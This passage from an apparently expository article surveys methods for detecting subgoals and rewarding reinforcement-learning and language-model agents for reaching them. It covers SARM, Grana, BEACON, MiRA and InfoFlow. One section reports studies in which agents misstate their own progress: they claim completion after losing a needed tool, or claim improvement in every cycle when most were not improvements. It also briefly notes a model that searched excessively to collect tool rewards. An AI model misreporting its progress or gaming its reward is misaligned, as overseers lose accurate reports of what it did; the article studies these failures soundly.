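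The network's predictions are also unreliable in states that no demonstration visited. Paul and colleagues train a second network to recognize unfamiliar states, and give those states a potential of zero. This avoids rewarding arbitrary guesses, but it can penalize a new route. If every expert used the door, an agent's potential could drop to zero when it went through a hole in the wall instead.

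Failed attempts can help find subgoals too. In Xu and Fekri (2024), *Learning Hidden Subgoals under Temporal Ordering Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, the only feedback the agent gets is whether each attempt succeeded. In one example, a robot has to collect a diamond within a time limit. It must first charge its battery, then fetch either a board or a wheel to cross a river. The robot isn't told that any of these objects matter.

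Xu and Fekri's method, LSTOC, finds the subgoals one at a time. It keeps only the first visit to each state in an attempt, then trains a network to give high scores to states that appear in successful attempts but not in failed ones. Several states may qualify, including the charger and the diamond, so the training also favours states that come earlier. The agent adds the highest-scoring state to a tree, practises reaching it, and collects new attempts from there to find the next subgoal. In the example, it finds the charger, the wheel and the diamond, then returns to the charger and finds the board as an alternative to the wheel. It stops when the tree accounts for every successful attempt.

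The tree keeps a separate branch for each route, which a single list can't do. But the method can't start until some attempts have succeeded.

### Lists written by language models

A language model can write a list of subgoals without seeing any attempts. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write subgoals for agents that do tasks on websites. The model receives the task, the current state of the web page, and two worked examples for each category of website. The researchers shuffle the examples so that the model doesn't just copy their pattern. They then compare the subgoals achieved in recorded attempts with the final results and revise the prompt until they find the version that works best.

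Even with the best prompt, only 60% of successful attempts achieved every subgoal. The researchers attribute this to agents sometimes finding valid routes that bypassed a subgoal. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro also decided whether each subgoal had been achieved, so it may have missed some that the agents did achieve.

In *STO-RL*, a method for learning from recorded attempts, Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a language model a description of the task and its states, including a map for mazes. The model returns an ordered list of subgoals and a detector, which is a function that assigns each state to a stage. They tried four models on the same maze. Dead ends sometimes misled ChatGPT 5.0 and DeepSeek-R1, though the overall order of the subgoals was still largely correct. A subgoal in a dead end is not a landmark, since the agent can reach the goal without going there.

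Training with ChatGPT's subgoals helped anyway. In this maze, the agent reached the goal in 55% of test attempts, compared with 17% for the same learning algorithm without subgoals. In a simpler U-shaped maze, the figures were 68% and 24%. A list of subgoals can evidently be useful for training even if it doesn't meet all the conditions for measuring progress.

### Checking the state directly

A program that can read the environment's state can check most subgoals exactly. To count subgoals that the agent has since undone, it also has to record them as the agent achieves them. Gu and colleagues' function keeps no such record, so an agent that walks back through the maze returns to an earlier stage.

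State checks are usually available in simulations and software. A robot folding a real shirt has only camera images and joint positions, so its detector has to estimate which stage the task has reached.

### Estimating the stage from video

SARM makes this estimate in two steps. It receives the first frame of the attempt and eight more at one-second intervals, together with the robot's joint positions. One network estimates which stage the robot is in. A second network receives that answer and estimates how much of the stage is complete. For stage $k$, the two estimates give an overall progress of

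$$\hat{y} = P_{k-1} + \bar{\alpha}_k \hat{\tau}$$

where $\hat{\tau}$ is the estimated progress within the stage, from 0 to 1, $\bar{\alpha}_k$ is the average share of the task's time that the stage takes, and $P_{k-1}$ is the total share of all earlier stages.

On the coarse list, the average shares are 5% for grabbing the shirt, 5% for moving it, 25% for flattening, 55% for folding and 10% for putting it away. Progress is therefore 0.35 when the shirt is flat but the robot hasn't begun to fold it, although three of the five stages are complete. Halfway through folding, it is $0.35 + 0.55 \times 0.5$, or about 0.63.

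The training labels follow the same formula. Each stage's start and end values are the same in every demonstration, and the labels rise evenly with time between them. Chen and colleagues contrast this with labelling each frame by the share of the whole demonstration that has elapsed. Flattening takes much longer in some demonstrations than in others, so under that scheme the same flat shirt could be labelled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

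The SARM paper compares its model with ReWiND, which estimates overall progress directly. On new demonstrations, SARM's mean squared error was 0.009 and ReWiND's was 0.019, or typical errors of about 0.09 and 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model also sorted 36 attempts by a trained robot into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM got 35 right and ReWiND got 27. In one failed attempt, the robot almost folded the shirt, then crumpled it up again and put it in the corner. ReWiND gave the final state a high score, apparently because it looked like the end of a successful attempt.

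A model with low error on demonstrations can still be poor at detecting failures. Demonstrations nearly always move forward, so a model can score well on them without ever predicting a drop in progress. To prevent this, the researchers add a few earlier frames in reverse order to the end of training clips, as if the work were being undone. Without these reversed frames, SARM had a slightly lower error on demonstrations, 0.008, but sorted only 30 of the 36 robot attempts correctly.

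The quality of the estimates also affected what the robot learned. The researchers trained robots to imitate demonstrations, giving more weight to moments when estimated progress rose. When the shirt started out crumpled, the robot succeeded in 8 of 12 trials with SARM's estimates, 3 of 12 with ReWiND's, and none without weighting.

### Using one detector for many tasks

SARM's first network can identify only the stages of one task, so a new task requires new annotations and training. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces these stages with 21 basic actions that recur across tasks, such as pulling and pouring, plus a category for everything else. One network identifies the current action, and another uses it to estimate overall progress.

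On ten tasks, SARM2's mean squared error was 0.020, compared with 0.036 for ReWiND and, among general-purpose models, 0.093 for Robometer and 0.107 for TOPReward. SARM2's error rose to 0.034 without the action recognition. These figures aren't comparable with SARM's 0.009 because the tasks and labels are different.

SARM2 also moves away from counting subgoals. A robot that clears eight plates picks up a plate eight times, so the basic action alone doesn't show how far the task has got. The second network therefore learns to predict the negative of the share of steps remaining, $-(T-t)/T$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total. This equals $t/T - 1$, so the label is again the share of time elapsed, minus 1. The SARM paper argued against this scheme, but the SARM2 researchers chose it because they found it easier to adapt to robot attempts of different lengths.

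*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) returns to a list of subgoals but makes it part of the model's input. The model takes descriptions of the subgoals in ordinary language, picks the one the robot is working on, and estimates progress within it. If $k$ of $K$ subgoals are complete and the current one has progress $p$, the overall progress is $(k+p)/K$. A user can reorder the subgoals, or supply a coarser or finer list, without changing the model's design.

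Grana and SARM also label mistakes differently. In SARM, a robot that keeps fumbling with a screw gains progress as time passes. Grana's annotators mark periods of poor execution, when progress rises more slowly, and of failure, when progress on the current subgoal returns to zero. If a robot building a model airplane has finished six of nine subgoals and drops the screw halfway through the seventh, its progress falls from 6.5/9 to 6/9. The formula still counts all six earlier subgoals, so it would overstate progress if the robot had also knocked off a wing it had already attached.

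Annotators took 1.1 minutes per minute of video to mark only the subgoals, 1.5 minutes to mark the subgoals and the quality of execution, and 2.6 minutes to score progress directly.

Cao and colleagues compared the models on five assembly tasks. They trained Grana, SARM and SARM2 on 15 labelled attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, had no such training but received the list of subgoals. The table gives the root mean squared error, measured in subgoals.

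| Task | Subgoals (at most) | SARM | SARM2 | GPT-6 Astra | Grana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 3 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Fire truck | 9 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Airplane | 9 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Red car | 10 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Pupgo car | 18 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.81 | 0.26 |

Picking the right subgoal seems to be most of the difficulty. Before training on the red car, Grana picked the right one 69% of the time, and its error was 1.38 subgoals. When the researchers gave it GPT-6 Astra's choices, which were right 87% of the time, its error fell to 0.49. After training on 15 attempts, Grana picked the right subgoal 95% of the time by itself.

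GPT-6 Astra also did much better with the list. Its error was 0.52 when it picked a subgoal first and 1.58 when it estimated overall progress directly. But each estimate took about 42 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds for Grana, and checking one attempt of average length once per second cost about $38. This is too slow and expensive for most training, which may need estimates for thousands of attempts.

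### How small errors add up

Suppose a detector for the grid world has a false-positive rate of 5% for each of the four subgoals. In other words, if the agent hasn't achieved a subgoal during an attempt, there is a 5% chance that the detector reports it anyway. If the errors are independent, the chance that an attempt with no subgoals shows at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19 .$$

Almost one in five complete failures would look like a near miss. With 20 subgoals, the figure would be 64%.

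False positives matter most early in training, when real achievements are rare. If the agent picks up the key in one attempt out of 100, the detector reports about one real success and five false ones. Most of the reward for picking up the key then goes to attempts in which the agent didn't pick it up.

A false-report rate of 5% per attempt is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because a false report at any step permanently adds a subgoal to the count. If the detector checks all 100 steps and its errors are independent, it can give a false report on only about one check in 2,000.

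The detector can make fewer false counts if it counts a subgoal only after counting all the earlier ones. An attempt that achieves nothing then gets a positive count only if the detector wrongly reports the key, which has a 5% chance instead of 19%. However, the rule makes missed subgoals lower the count more, because a detector that misses the key also can't count the door, the box or the mark. If the detector also misses 5% of the subgoals that the agent achieves, a perfect attempt has an average count of 3.8 without the rule and 3.5 with it.

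In practice, errors are often correlated. If an agent falsely states that it has finished, a language model used as the judge may mark all four subgoals as achieved. If the errors always occurred together, only 5% of empty attempts would show any progress, but all of those would look like complete successes.

### When agents report their own progress

The easiest way to detect achieved subgoals is often to prompt the agent, when it is a language model, for an estimate of its own progress. Many software frameworks use such estimates to decide whether an agent should continue. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested their accuracy in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*.

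The researchers used τ²-bench, a test in which language models help simulated customers with problems such as a slow phone connection. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. To find the correct label, the researchers replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. The state couldn't distinguish the first two labels, so they accepted either one until the agent made its first change.

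Four of the eleven models that completed the full telecom test usually left out the label. The table shows how often some of the others gave the right label.

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were reliable at the beginning and end but almost always wrong in between. The five models that did worst partway through understated their progress far more often than they overstated it. In 82–90% of their errors, they chose a stage the agent had already left, and in the rest they marked the task as complete.

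GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes partway through tasks, but it often failed to report when a task was finished. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had a similar weakness. The models may have labeled a task "completed" only after the customer confirmed that the problem was solved, which would differ from the benchmark's definition. The scores also depend on how the scoring program reads the labels. GPT-6 Astra put its labels inside a block of structured data, and the strict version of the program marked all of them wrong.

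Wang and colleagues also built scripted tasks in which they could change the circumstances without changing the true stage. In one test, they took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. The task was still unfinished, but the share of false reports of completion rose from 6% to 64% across nine models. The agents may have been reporting that their own part was over. A detector that checks the environment wouldn't make this mistake.

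These labels distinguish only four broad stages, and the models had to judge them from conversations they had taken part in. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied a harder case, in which the agent couldn't see the result that mattered. It repeatedly revised a piece of work for simulated users, and the users' behaviour determined whether each revision had helped. The researchers isolated the simulation so that the agent couldn't inspect or alter it, and compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a revision:

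- The agent judged its own work.
- A separate language model read the full work, the latest changes and its own past decisions.
- An outside program measured the effect on the simulated users.

The agent said it had made an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. When the agent decided which revisions to keep, it kept them all, and later changes left the result 19% below the best it had reached. The separate judge was more selective but not much more accurate. Of the revisions it accepted, 44% made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

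The outside program had an advantage because it read the same measure that the researchers used to define progress, so they added a task in which the work itself showed whether it met the requirements. In that task, the separate judge accepted no false progress. This was a small pilot study, but it suggests choosing subgoals that a judge can check by examining the work. For example, a judge that reads a web page can check whether it has a contact form, but not whether more visitors use the form.

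### How fine should the list be?

Adding subgoals shortens the stretches in which the agent gets no feedback. On SARM's coarse list, folding is a single stage that takes 55% of the time. On the fine list, the longest stage is flattening, at 26%. The length of the longest gap largely determines how much subgoals speed up learning, and the fine list roughly halves it. Shortening it much further would be hard, because flattening takes a different number of movements depending on how the shirt lies, so there is no standard sequence of movements to list as subgoals.

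Each added subgoal is another one that a successful attempt may skip. If successful attempts skip each subgoal 5% of the time, independently of the others, 81% of them achieve every subgoal on a list of four, but only 36% achieve every subgoal on a list of 20. The same percentages would be recorded as achieving every subgoal if the agent always achieved them all but the detector independently missed each one 5% of the time.

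On the other hand, each error on a longer list changes the progress fraction by less. With a false-positive rate of 5%, attempts that achieve nothing have an average progress fraction of 0.05 whether there are four subgoals or 20. A longer list therefore needn't make average scores less accurate, as long as the error rate for each subgoal stays the same. But that rate may rise, because neighbouring subgoals on a finer list look more alike. For example, "the shirt is folded" is easier to recognise than "the near side is folded but the far side isn't".

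The evidence on this point is mixed. When Chen and colleagues trained SARM only on the fine list, its error on demonstrations was 0.027, and it sorted 20 of the 36 robot attempts correctly. With only the coarse list, the error was 0.013 and it sorted 32 correctly. But the fine list came with 200 demonstrations and the coarse one with 500, and the researchers attribute the fine-only version's poor result to its smaller and less varied data. The version trained on both lists did best, sorting 35 correctly.

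In Cao and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra did worst on the task with the most subgoals, with an error of about a tenth of the whole task. Grana's error on that task was about 1.4% of the whole, its smallest share on any task. The tasks themselves were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a longer list, but it shows that a trained detector can handle 18 subgoals.

SARM and Grana partly avoid the choice between coarse and fine lists by estimating progress within each subgoal. The agent gets continuous feedback, while the list can stay short enough for people to label the subgoals and for the detector to recognise them. If Grana picks the right subgoal, a wrong estimate within it can change the total by at most $1/K$, or 0.25 on a list of four, but picking the wrong subgoal can cause a much larger error.

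## What happens when AI agents are trained on subgoals?

In the video game Minecraft, the player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, the player has to gather wood, make tools, use them to dig up stone and iron, and then dig deep underground with an iron pickaxe. An agent rewarded only for getting a diamond would have almost no chance of ever finding one, so researchers usually also reward it for collecting the items along the way.

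### From a log to a diamond

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) rewarded an agent for obtaining 12 items: a log, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, a furnace, iron ore, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and the diamond. Each item earns 1 point the first time the agent obtains it in an episode, so apart from tiny rewards tied to changes in health, the agent's total reward is the number of subgoals it has achieved. The agent also sees the largest number of each item it has held so far, so it can tell which subgoals it has achieved.

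The list is almost a chain, but sticks and crafting tables both need planks and neither needs the other. The first copy of an item earns the reward, but the agent often needs more than one. A crafting table, for example, takes four planks.

Hafner and colleagues' algorithm, Dreamer, learns a model of the game that predicts the results of its actions, including the rewards. It then improves its policy on short imagined sequences of play. In all ten training runs, Dreamer found diamonds within 100 million steps. Several other algorithms reached the iron pickaxe, the eleventh of the 12 subgoals, but none found a diamond, so subgoal rewards alone were not enough. Since every algorithm received these rewards, the comparison doesn't show how much they helped Dreamer.

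Under the game's normal rules, the agent could not have reached even the first subgoal. Breaking a block can require holding a button for hundreds of steps, and an agent that picks at random from 25 actions has a chance of about $10^{-560}$ of choosing the same one 400 times in a row. The researchers therefore made blocks break within a few steps, as earlier work had done. A later version, Dreamer 4, avoids the exploration problem by learning from recorded data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way.

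An earlier OpenAI project changed the subgoal rewards as the agent learned. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, asked an agent to obtain one of 107 Minecraft items on command. When they picked the target at random and rewarded nothing else, the agent learned to obtain only 17 items in more than 5% of attempts. They then made three changes, each of which increased the number of items learned:

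- The agent got a bonus for any new item it obtained in an episode, even if it wasn't the target.
- The bonus stopped for items that the agent could already obtain reliably.
- Training concentrated on targets whose success rate was changing.

With all three, the agent learned 82 items. The researchers tracked changes in the success rate because the rate itself can be misleading. An agent that starts in a jungle 20% of the time can't collect jungle planks in more than 20% of attempts, however skilled it is. They also had to include targets whose success rate was falling, because when they tracked only improvements, the agent repeatedly forgot many items and had to relearn them. They trained each version only once, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

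### Cutting attempts at their subgoals

Dreamer gets a reward as soon as the agent achieves a subgoal, then works out which earlier actions deserve credit. The training algorithm GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so it often penalized correct early actions in ALFWorld's household chores. Wang and colleagues developed BEACON to prevent this and describe it in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*.

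The agent makes eight attempts at each task. A program searches each attempt for signs of an achieved subgoal, such as a message that the agent has picked up or heated an object, and splits the attempt into segments after each one. Attempt B in the grid world, in which the agent lifted the box but never put it on the mark, would have four segments: steps 1–12 (the key), 13–20 (the door), 21–31 (the box) and 32–100, in which the agent achieved no subgoal.

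BEACON then rewards every action in a completed segment, with larger rewards for actions closer to the subgoal. If the agent achieves subgoal $k$ at step $t_k$, the action at an earlier step $t$ in that segment earns

$$r_t = R\,\delta^{\,t_k - t}$$

where $R$ is the reward for the subgoal and $\delta$ is 0.95. If $R$ is 1, taking the key at step 12 earns 1, the action before it earns 0.95, and the first action earns 0.57. Actions in the unfinished last segment earn nothing.

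Next, BEACON makes two comparisons. The first, as in GRPO, takes the final reward of each attempt, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, every action in it gets a score of about 2.6, and every action in the other seven gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every action gets zero.

The second comparison covers one segment at a time and includes only the attempts that achieved its subgoal. BEACON averages the reward per step in that segment for each of these attempts, takes the mean of these averages, and subtracts it from each action's reward. Suppose attempt B took the key at step 12 and one other attempt took it at step 30. Their average rewards per step are 0.77 and 0.52, with a mean of 0.64. Taking the key then gets $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$ in both attempts. Only the last nine actions of each segment have rewards above the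 mean, so training favours the faster route, where three actions get a negative value, over the slower one, where 21 do.

Finally, BEACON adds the two values for each action. In a group with one success, taking the key in attempt B gets about −0.4 from the first comparison and 0.36 from the second, so the penalty nearly disappears. If the whole group fails, taking the key still gets 0.36, whereas GRPO would provide no training signal.

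This method assumes that what happens after a subgoal depends little on how the agent reached it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that limits on time and inventory can break this assumption. An agent that takes a slow, safe route to the box may have too little time left to put it on the mark.

BEACON was tested on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (a text-based simulation of school science experiments). The table gives success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GiGPO is an earlier method that compares actions taken in identical states.

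| Tasks | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, short | 76.7% | 90.7% | 96.8% |
| ALFWorld, medium | 73.9% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| ALFWorld, long | 53.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% |
| ALFWorld, all | 72.8% | 86.1% | 91.4% |
| WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 75.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 21.1% | 25.8% | 45.3% |

The largest gain over GRPO was on long ALFWorld tasks, from 53.5% to 92.9%. "Long" seems to mean only one of ALFWorld's six task types, in which the agent has to handle two objects, because every method has identical results on long tasks and on this type. The researchers evaluated each model on 128 samples covering all six types, so probably at most a few dozen were long tasks.

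They also report that 82.0% of attempts gave a useful learning signal with BEACON, compared with 23.7% with GRPO. The second figure seems to leave out what GRPO learns from failed attempts. The difference is smaller on another of their measures. By the end of training, about 55% of samples had almost no effect under GRPO, compared with about 10% under BEACON, so the share giving a signal was twice as high with BEACON. BEACON reached a success rate of 60% after 50 rounds of training, while GRPO took 120.

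### Which parts of BEACON matter?

Wang and colleagues trained several versions of BEACON with one part removed or changed.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Half the subgoals missing | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Cuts at five random points | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| Reward only for the action that achieves the subgoal | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| Same reward for every action in a segment | 71.8% | 64.1% |
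| No whole-task comparison | 23.4% | 67.9% |
| No segment comparison (same as GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |

Without the whole-task comparison, success on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4%, far below GRPO, which uses only the final result. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent trained only on segments can learn actions that achieve subgoals but lead to failure later, and that it needs the final result to correct this. In WebShop, achieving the subgoals corresponds more closely to completing the task, so success fell only to 67.9%, still 11 points above GRPO.

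The formula may also help explain the collapse. The segment comparison leaves out attempts that didn't achieve the subgoal and gives no value to actions after the last achieved subgoal, so the 69 steps spent carrying the box around in attempt B would get neither credit nor blame. Only the whole-task comparison scores stopping at three subgoals lower than finishing.

Cutting at random points was barely better than GRPO, so most of the benefit comes from cutting at real subgoals. With half of the subgoals missing, BEACON kept more than half of its advantage over GRPO on both tasks, which is encouraging for anyone whose detector misses some subgoals. The test didn't cover a detector that sometimes reports subgoals the agent hasn't achieved.

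Giving every action in a segment the same reward produced about the same result as GRPO on ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to misleading credit for unimportant actions. But if all the rewards in a segment are equal, they equal the mean, so the printed formula gives every action a segment value of zero. This version should therefore be the same as GRPO. On WebShop, however, it scored 64.1% and GRPO scored 56.8%. Either the program differs from the formula, or the results can vary by several points between runs.

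Some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. The researchers trained each version once, and with 128 test samples, a success rate between 55% and 90% has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 9 points. The drop to 23.4% is much too large to be explained by the small number of test samples.

### Estimating progress between subgoals

BEACON gives credit only after an agent achieves a subgoal. MiRA, the training method in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also estimates the agent's progress between subgoals. A separate research group, Wang and colleagues, used MiRA to train a web agent on subgoals generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested the agent on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop, a map and the code-hosting service GitLab.

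They first give each step of a successful attempt a progress label. If the attempt achieves subgoal $j$ at step $t_j$ and the next at step $t_{j+1}$, the label at a step $t$ between them is

$$p_t = \frac{1}{K}\left(j + \frac{t - t_j}{t_{j+1} - t_j}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of subgoals. In attempt C, which took the key at step 12 and opened the door at step 20, the label is 0.25 at step 12, 0.375 at step 16 and 0.5 at step 20. The last stretch is an exception. A web agent may meet the last condition but still have to check the page and end the session, so the label reaches 1 only when the attempt ends.

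Two neural networks then evaluate the agent's position. The progress critic learns to predict these labels from the task, the current page and the actions so far. The success critic learns from final results alone and estimates the probability that the agent will complete the task. After each action, the agent receives the usual reward plus

$$\alpha\,\bigl[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\bigr]$$

where $P$ is the estimated progress and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. This resembles potential-based shaping, but MiRA doesn't set the progress to zero at the end, so it gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

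The researchers use the final results to limit this risk. The success critic isn't given the subgoals, and the progress labels come only from successful attempts. If agents often achieve some subgoal and then fail, those failures don't train the progress critic to score that subgoal highly. But the progress critic also has few examples of things going wrong. Models of robot progress trained only on successful demonstrations had a similar weakness.

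After each round of training, the agent tries new tasks similar to those it failed, and its attempts become training data for the next round. With MiRA, the success rate of Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, rose from 6.4% to 43.0%, though most of this increase didn't come from subgoals.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then MiRA without the progress critic | about 35% |
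| Imitation, then full MiRA | 43.0% |

The fairest estimate of the benefit from subgoals is the difference between the last two rows, about 8 percentage points or 13 tasks. The result without the progress critic is an average of three runs. WebRL, an earlier method without subgoals, also reached about 35% from the same starting point.

Other parts of the training mattered as much. When the researchers replaced MiRA's rule for updating the policy with a more common one, the success rate reached only about 33%. MiRA also combines two estimates of how good an action was, one from the next step and one from the rest of the attempt. When they used only the next-step estimate, the success rate fell to about 25% in the early rounds, below where it had started, and later recovered to just over 37%.

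The subgoal reward helped the agent solve new tasks, as well as making it more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. When the researchers gave each agent eight tries per task, MiRA still solved 7.5 percentage points more tasks than the version without subgoals. It also got stuck repeating useless actions less often, in about 21% of attempts, compared with 33% after imitation alone and 25% with WebRL. But it more often stopped at the wrong page or gave a wrong answer, in about 31% of attempts. The researchers found this tendency in all the trained agents. They think that training taught the agents to finish even when unsure, and that the automatic judge made this worse because it checked whether the agent had reached the right page but often didn't check whether its answer was correct.

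They also point out that MiRA can't help an agent that never achieves the first subgoal. Imitation solved this problem in their experiment, much as faster block-breaking did in Minecraft.

### Adding the subgoals to the final reward

A simpler approach is to give each attempt a single reward that includes both its subgoals and its final result. Luo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *InfoFlow*, did this with agents that search for the answers to difficult questions. Such a question might require the agent to identify a person, then a company the person founded, then the city where it is based. Each intermediate person, place or thing is a subgoal. A language model lists them and gives each a weight according to its importance, and the weights add up to 1. The reward for an attempt is

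$$R = R_{\text{final}} + 0.3 \times (\text{total weight of the subgoals achieved})$$

where $R_{\text{final}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer earns at most 0.3, so it can never beat a correct one.

A policy that gives fewer correct answers can still have a higher average reward, but the 0.3 weight on subgoals limits how many fewer. Suppose every correct answer requires all the subgoals. A policy that succeeds half the time and achieves no subgoals otherwise averages $0.5 \times 1.3 = 0.65$. A policy that always achieves all the subgoals but answers correctly only 36% of the time averages $0.36 + 0.3 = 0.66$, which is higher. In general, if the best possible success rate is $S$, the subgoal reward can lower the success rate by at most $0.3(1-S)$, which is 15 percentage points here.

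This limit applies to the best policy under the rewards, but Luo and colleagues train with GRPO, which changes how strongly the rewards affect learning. When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards differ only because of the subgoals, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, so the factor of 0.3 cancels out. Suppose two of eight failed attempts achieve half the subgoals by weight and the others achieve none. The rewards are 0.15 and 0, but the two better attempts get a normalized reward of about 1.7, the same as if they had succeeded and the other six had failed. The agent can then learn from partial progress, but when successes are rare, the smaller weight on subgoals doesn't stop it from concentrating on them.

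The measured benefit of the subgoal reward was small. When Luo and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter agent without it, accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.5% on questions like those the agent had trained on, from 46.2% to 44.9% on average across seven other sets of questions, and from 23.2% to 21.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a harder test. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions, so the last difference is about 15 questions and could be due to chance. Leaving out an earlier stage of training, in which the agents imitated successful searches, lowered accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus much more, to 10.2%.

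InfoFlow's subgoal reward may have helped less than BEACON's because it gives the same credit to every action in an attempt, including the useless ones. InfoFlow also gives struggling agents hints during training, which may provide some of the same benefit as the subgoal reward. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so they don't show which explanation is right.

### Rewarding intermediate steps only after success

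Another way to combine the rewards is to reward intermediate steps only if the final answer is correct. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge which of two long answers to a question is better. The model can look up facts in Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before deciding. It gets a reward for a correct judgment, and only then can it get an additional reward for choosing the right search tool. Choosing a tool isn't a subgoal in the strict sense, because it is a step in the process rather than a condition on the world, but the same rule could apply to subgoals.

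Hu and colleagues tested what happened without each part of the rule. When they removed the tool reward, the model stopped searching, relied on its existing knowledge, and made worse judgments. When they gave the tool reward even if the final judgment was wrong, the model searched excessively because it could earn rewards just for searching. Doubling the weight of the tool reward made no significant difference as long as the model had to judge correctly to receive it.

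The next table applies both rules to the grid world. The four subgoals have equal weight, and achieving all of them is worth 0.3. The last row assumes a hole in the wall that lets the agent skip the key and the door.

| Attempt | Weighted sum | Only after success |
|---|---|---|
| A: no subgoals | 0 | 0 |
| B: three subgoals, then failure | 0.225 | 0 |
| C: success with all four subgoals | 1.3 | 1.3 |
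| Success through the hole, with two subgoals | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Rewarding subgoals only when the agent completes the task removes any incentive to collect subgoals and then fail, but near misses again get the same reward as complete failures. The bonus can only affect which way of succeeding the agent prefers. If every solution includes all the subgoals, every success gets the same bonus, so the rule doesn't change the agent's preferences at all.

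This suited Hu and colleagues' task, because a model that guesses which of two answers is better is right half the time. They had the model judge each pair five times as a group. If it guessed, about 94% of groups would contain both correct and incorrect judgments, so it would nearly always have something to learn from. If it succeeded only once in 100 attempts, about 95% of groups would contain no success, and it would receive no intermediate reward in them. Giving the intermediate reward only after success is therefore better for improving an agent at a task it can already do, while a weighted sum can help it reach its first successes.

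### Larger models and real tasks

The language models trained in these four studies are small by current standards, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. Larger models might benefit less. The BEACON study by Wang and colleagues tested two sizes, and the gain over GRPO was smaller for the larger model on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Gain with 1.5 billion parameters | Gain with 7 billion parameters |
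|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 18.6 points | 16.9 points |
| WebShop | 18.8 points | 13.6 points |
| ScienceWorld | 24.2 points | 15.2 points |

One likely reason is that the larger model succeeds more often without help, which leaves fewer near misses to learn from. A still larger model would probably gain little on these tasks, but it might gain as much on longer tasks that it usually fails. Results from two sizes of one model aren't enough to confirm either prediction.

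The simulated tasks also make subgoals unusually easy to use. ALFWorld signals when the agent has picked up an object, and ScienceWorld supplies the subgoals itself. Wang and colleagues warn that BEACON may not work where subgoals are unclear or a program can't check them. Many office tasks have subgoals like these. For example, a program can easily check that an agent has saved a report, but it's harder to check that the report's argument is finished.

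Simulations also let an agent fail many times quickly and without damaging anything. BEACON's agent made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks in every round of training, or 19,200 attempts over 150 rounds. For ALFWorld, this took about ten hours on eight graphics processors. A robot that needed five minutes per attempt would take more than two months to make as many, even if it ran continuously and never broke anything.

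## How well does the subgoal count predict success?

Researchers who train agents on subgoals usually still judge the agents by how often they complete the task. When few attempts succeed, many researchers also report the average progress fraction. How well that average predicts success depends mainly on which subgoals the agent fails to get past.

### One probability for each subgoal

Let $p_j$ be the chance that an agent achieves subgoal $j$ in an attempt that has achieved all the earlier ones. To reach a count of at least $k$, an attempt has to achieve each of the first $k$ subgoals in turn, so

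$$P(K \ge k) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k$$

where $K$ is the attempt's final count. An attempt that ends at 3 has reached "at least 1", "at least 2" and "at least 3", so the average count is the sum of these probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[K] = \sum_{k=1}^{n} p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k$$

If the last subgoal is task success, as in the grid world with the key and the box, the success rate is only the last term of this sum. Once the agent has achieved $k$ subgoals, its chance of success is again the product of the remaining chances, $p_{k+1} \times \cdots \times p_n$.

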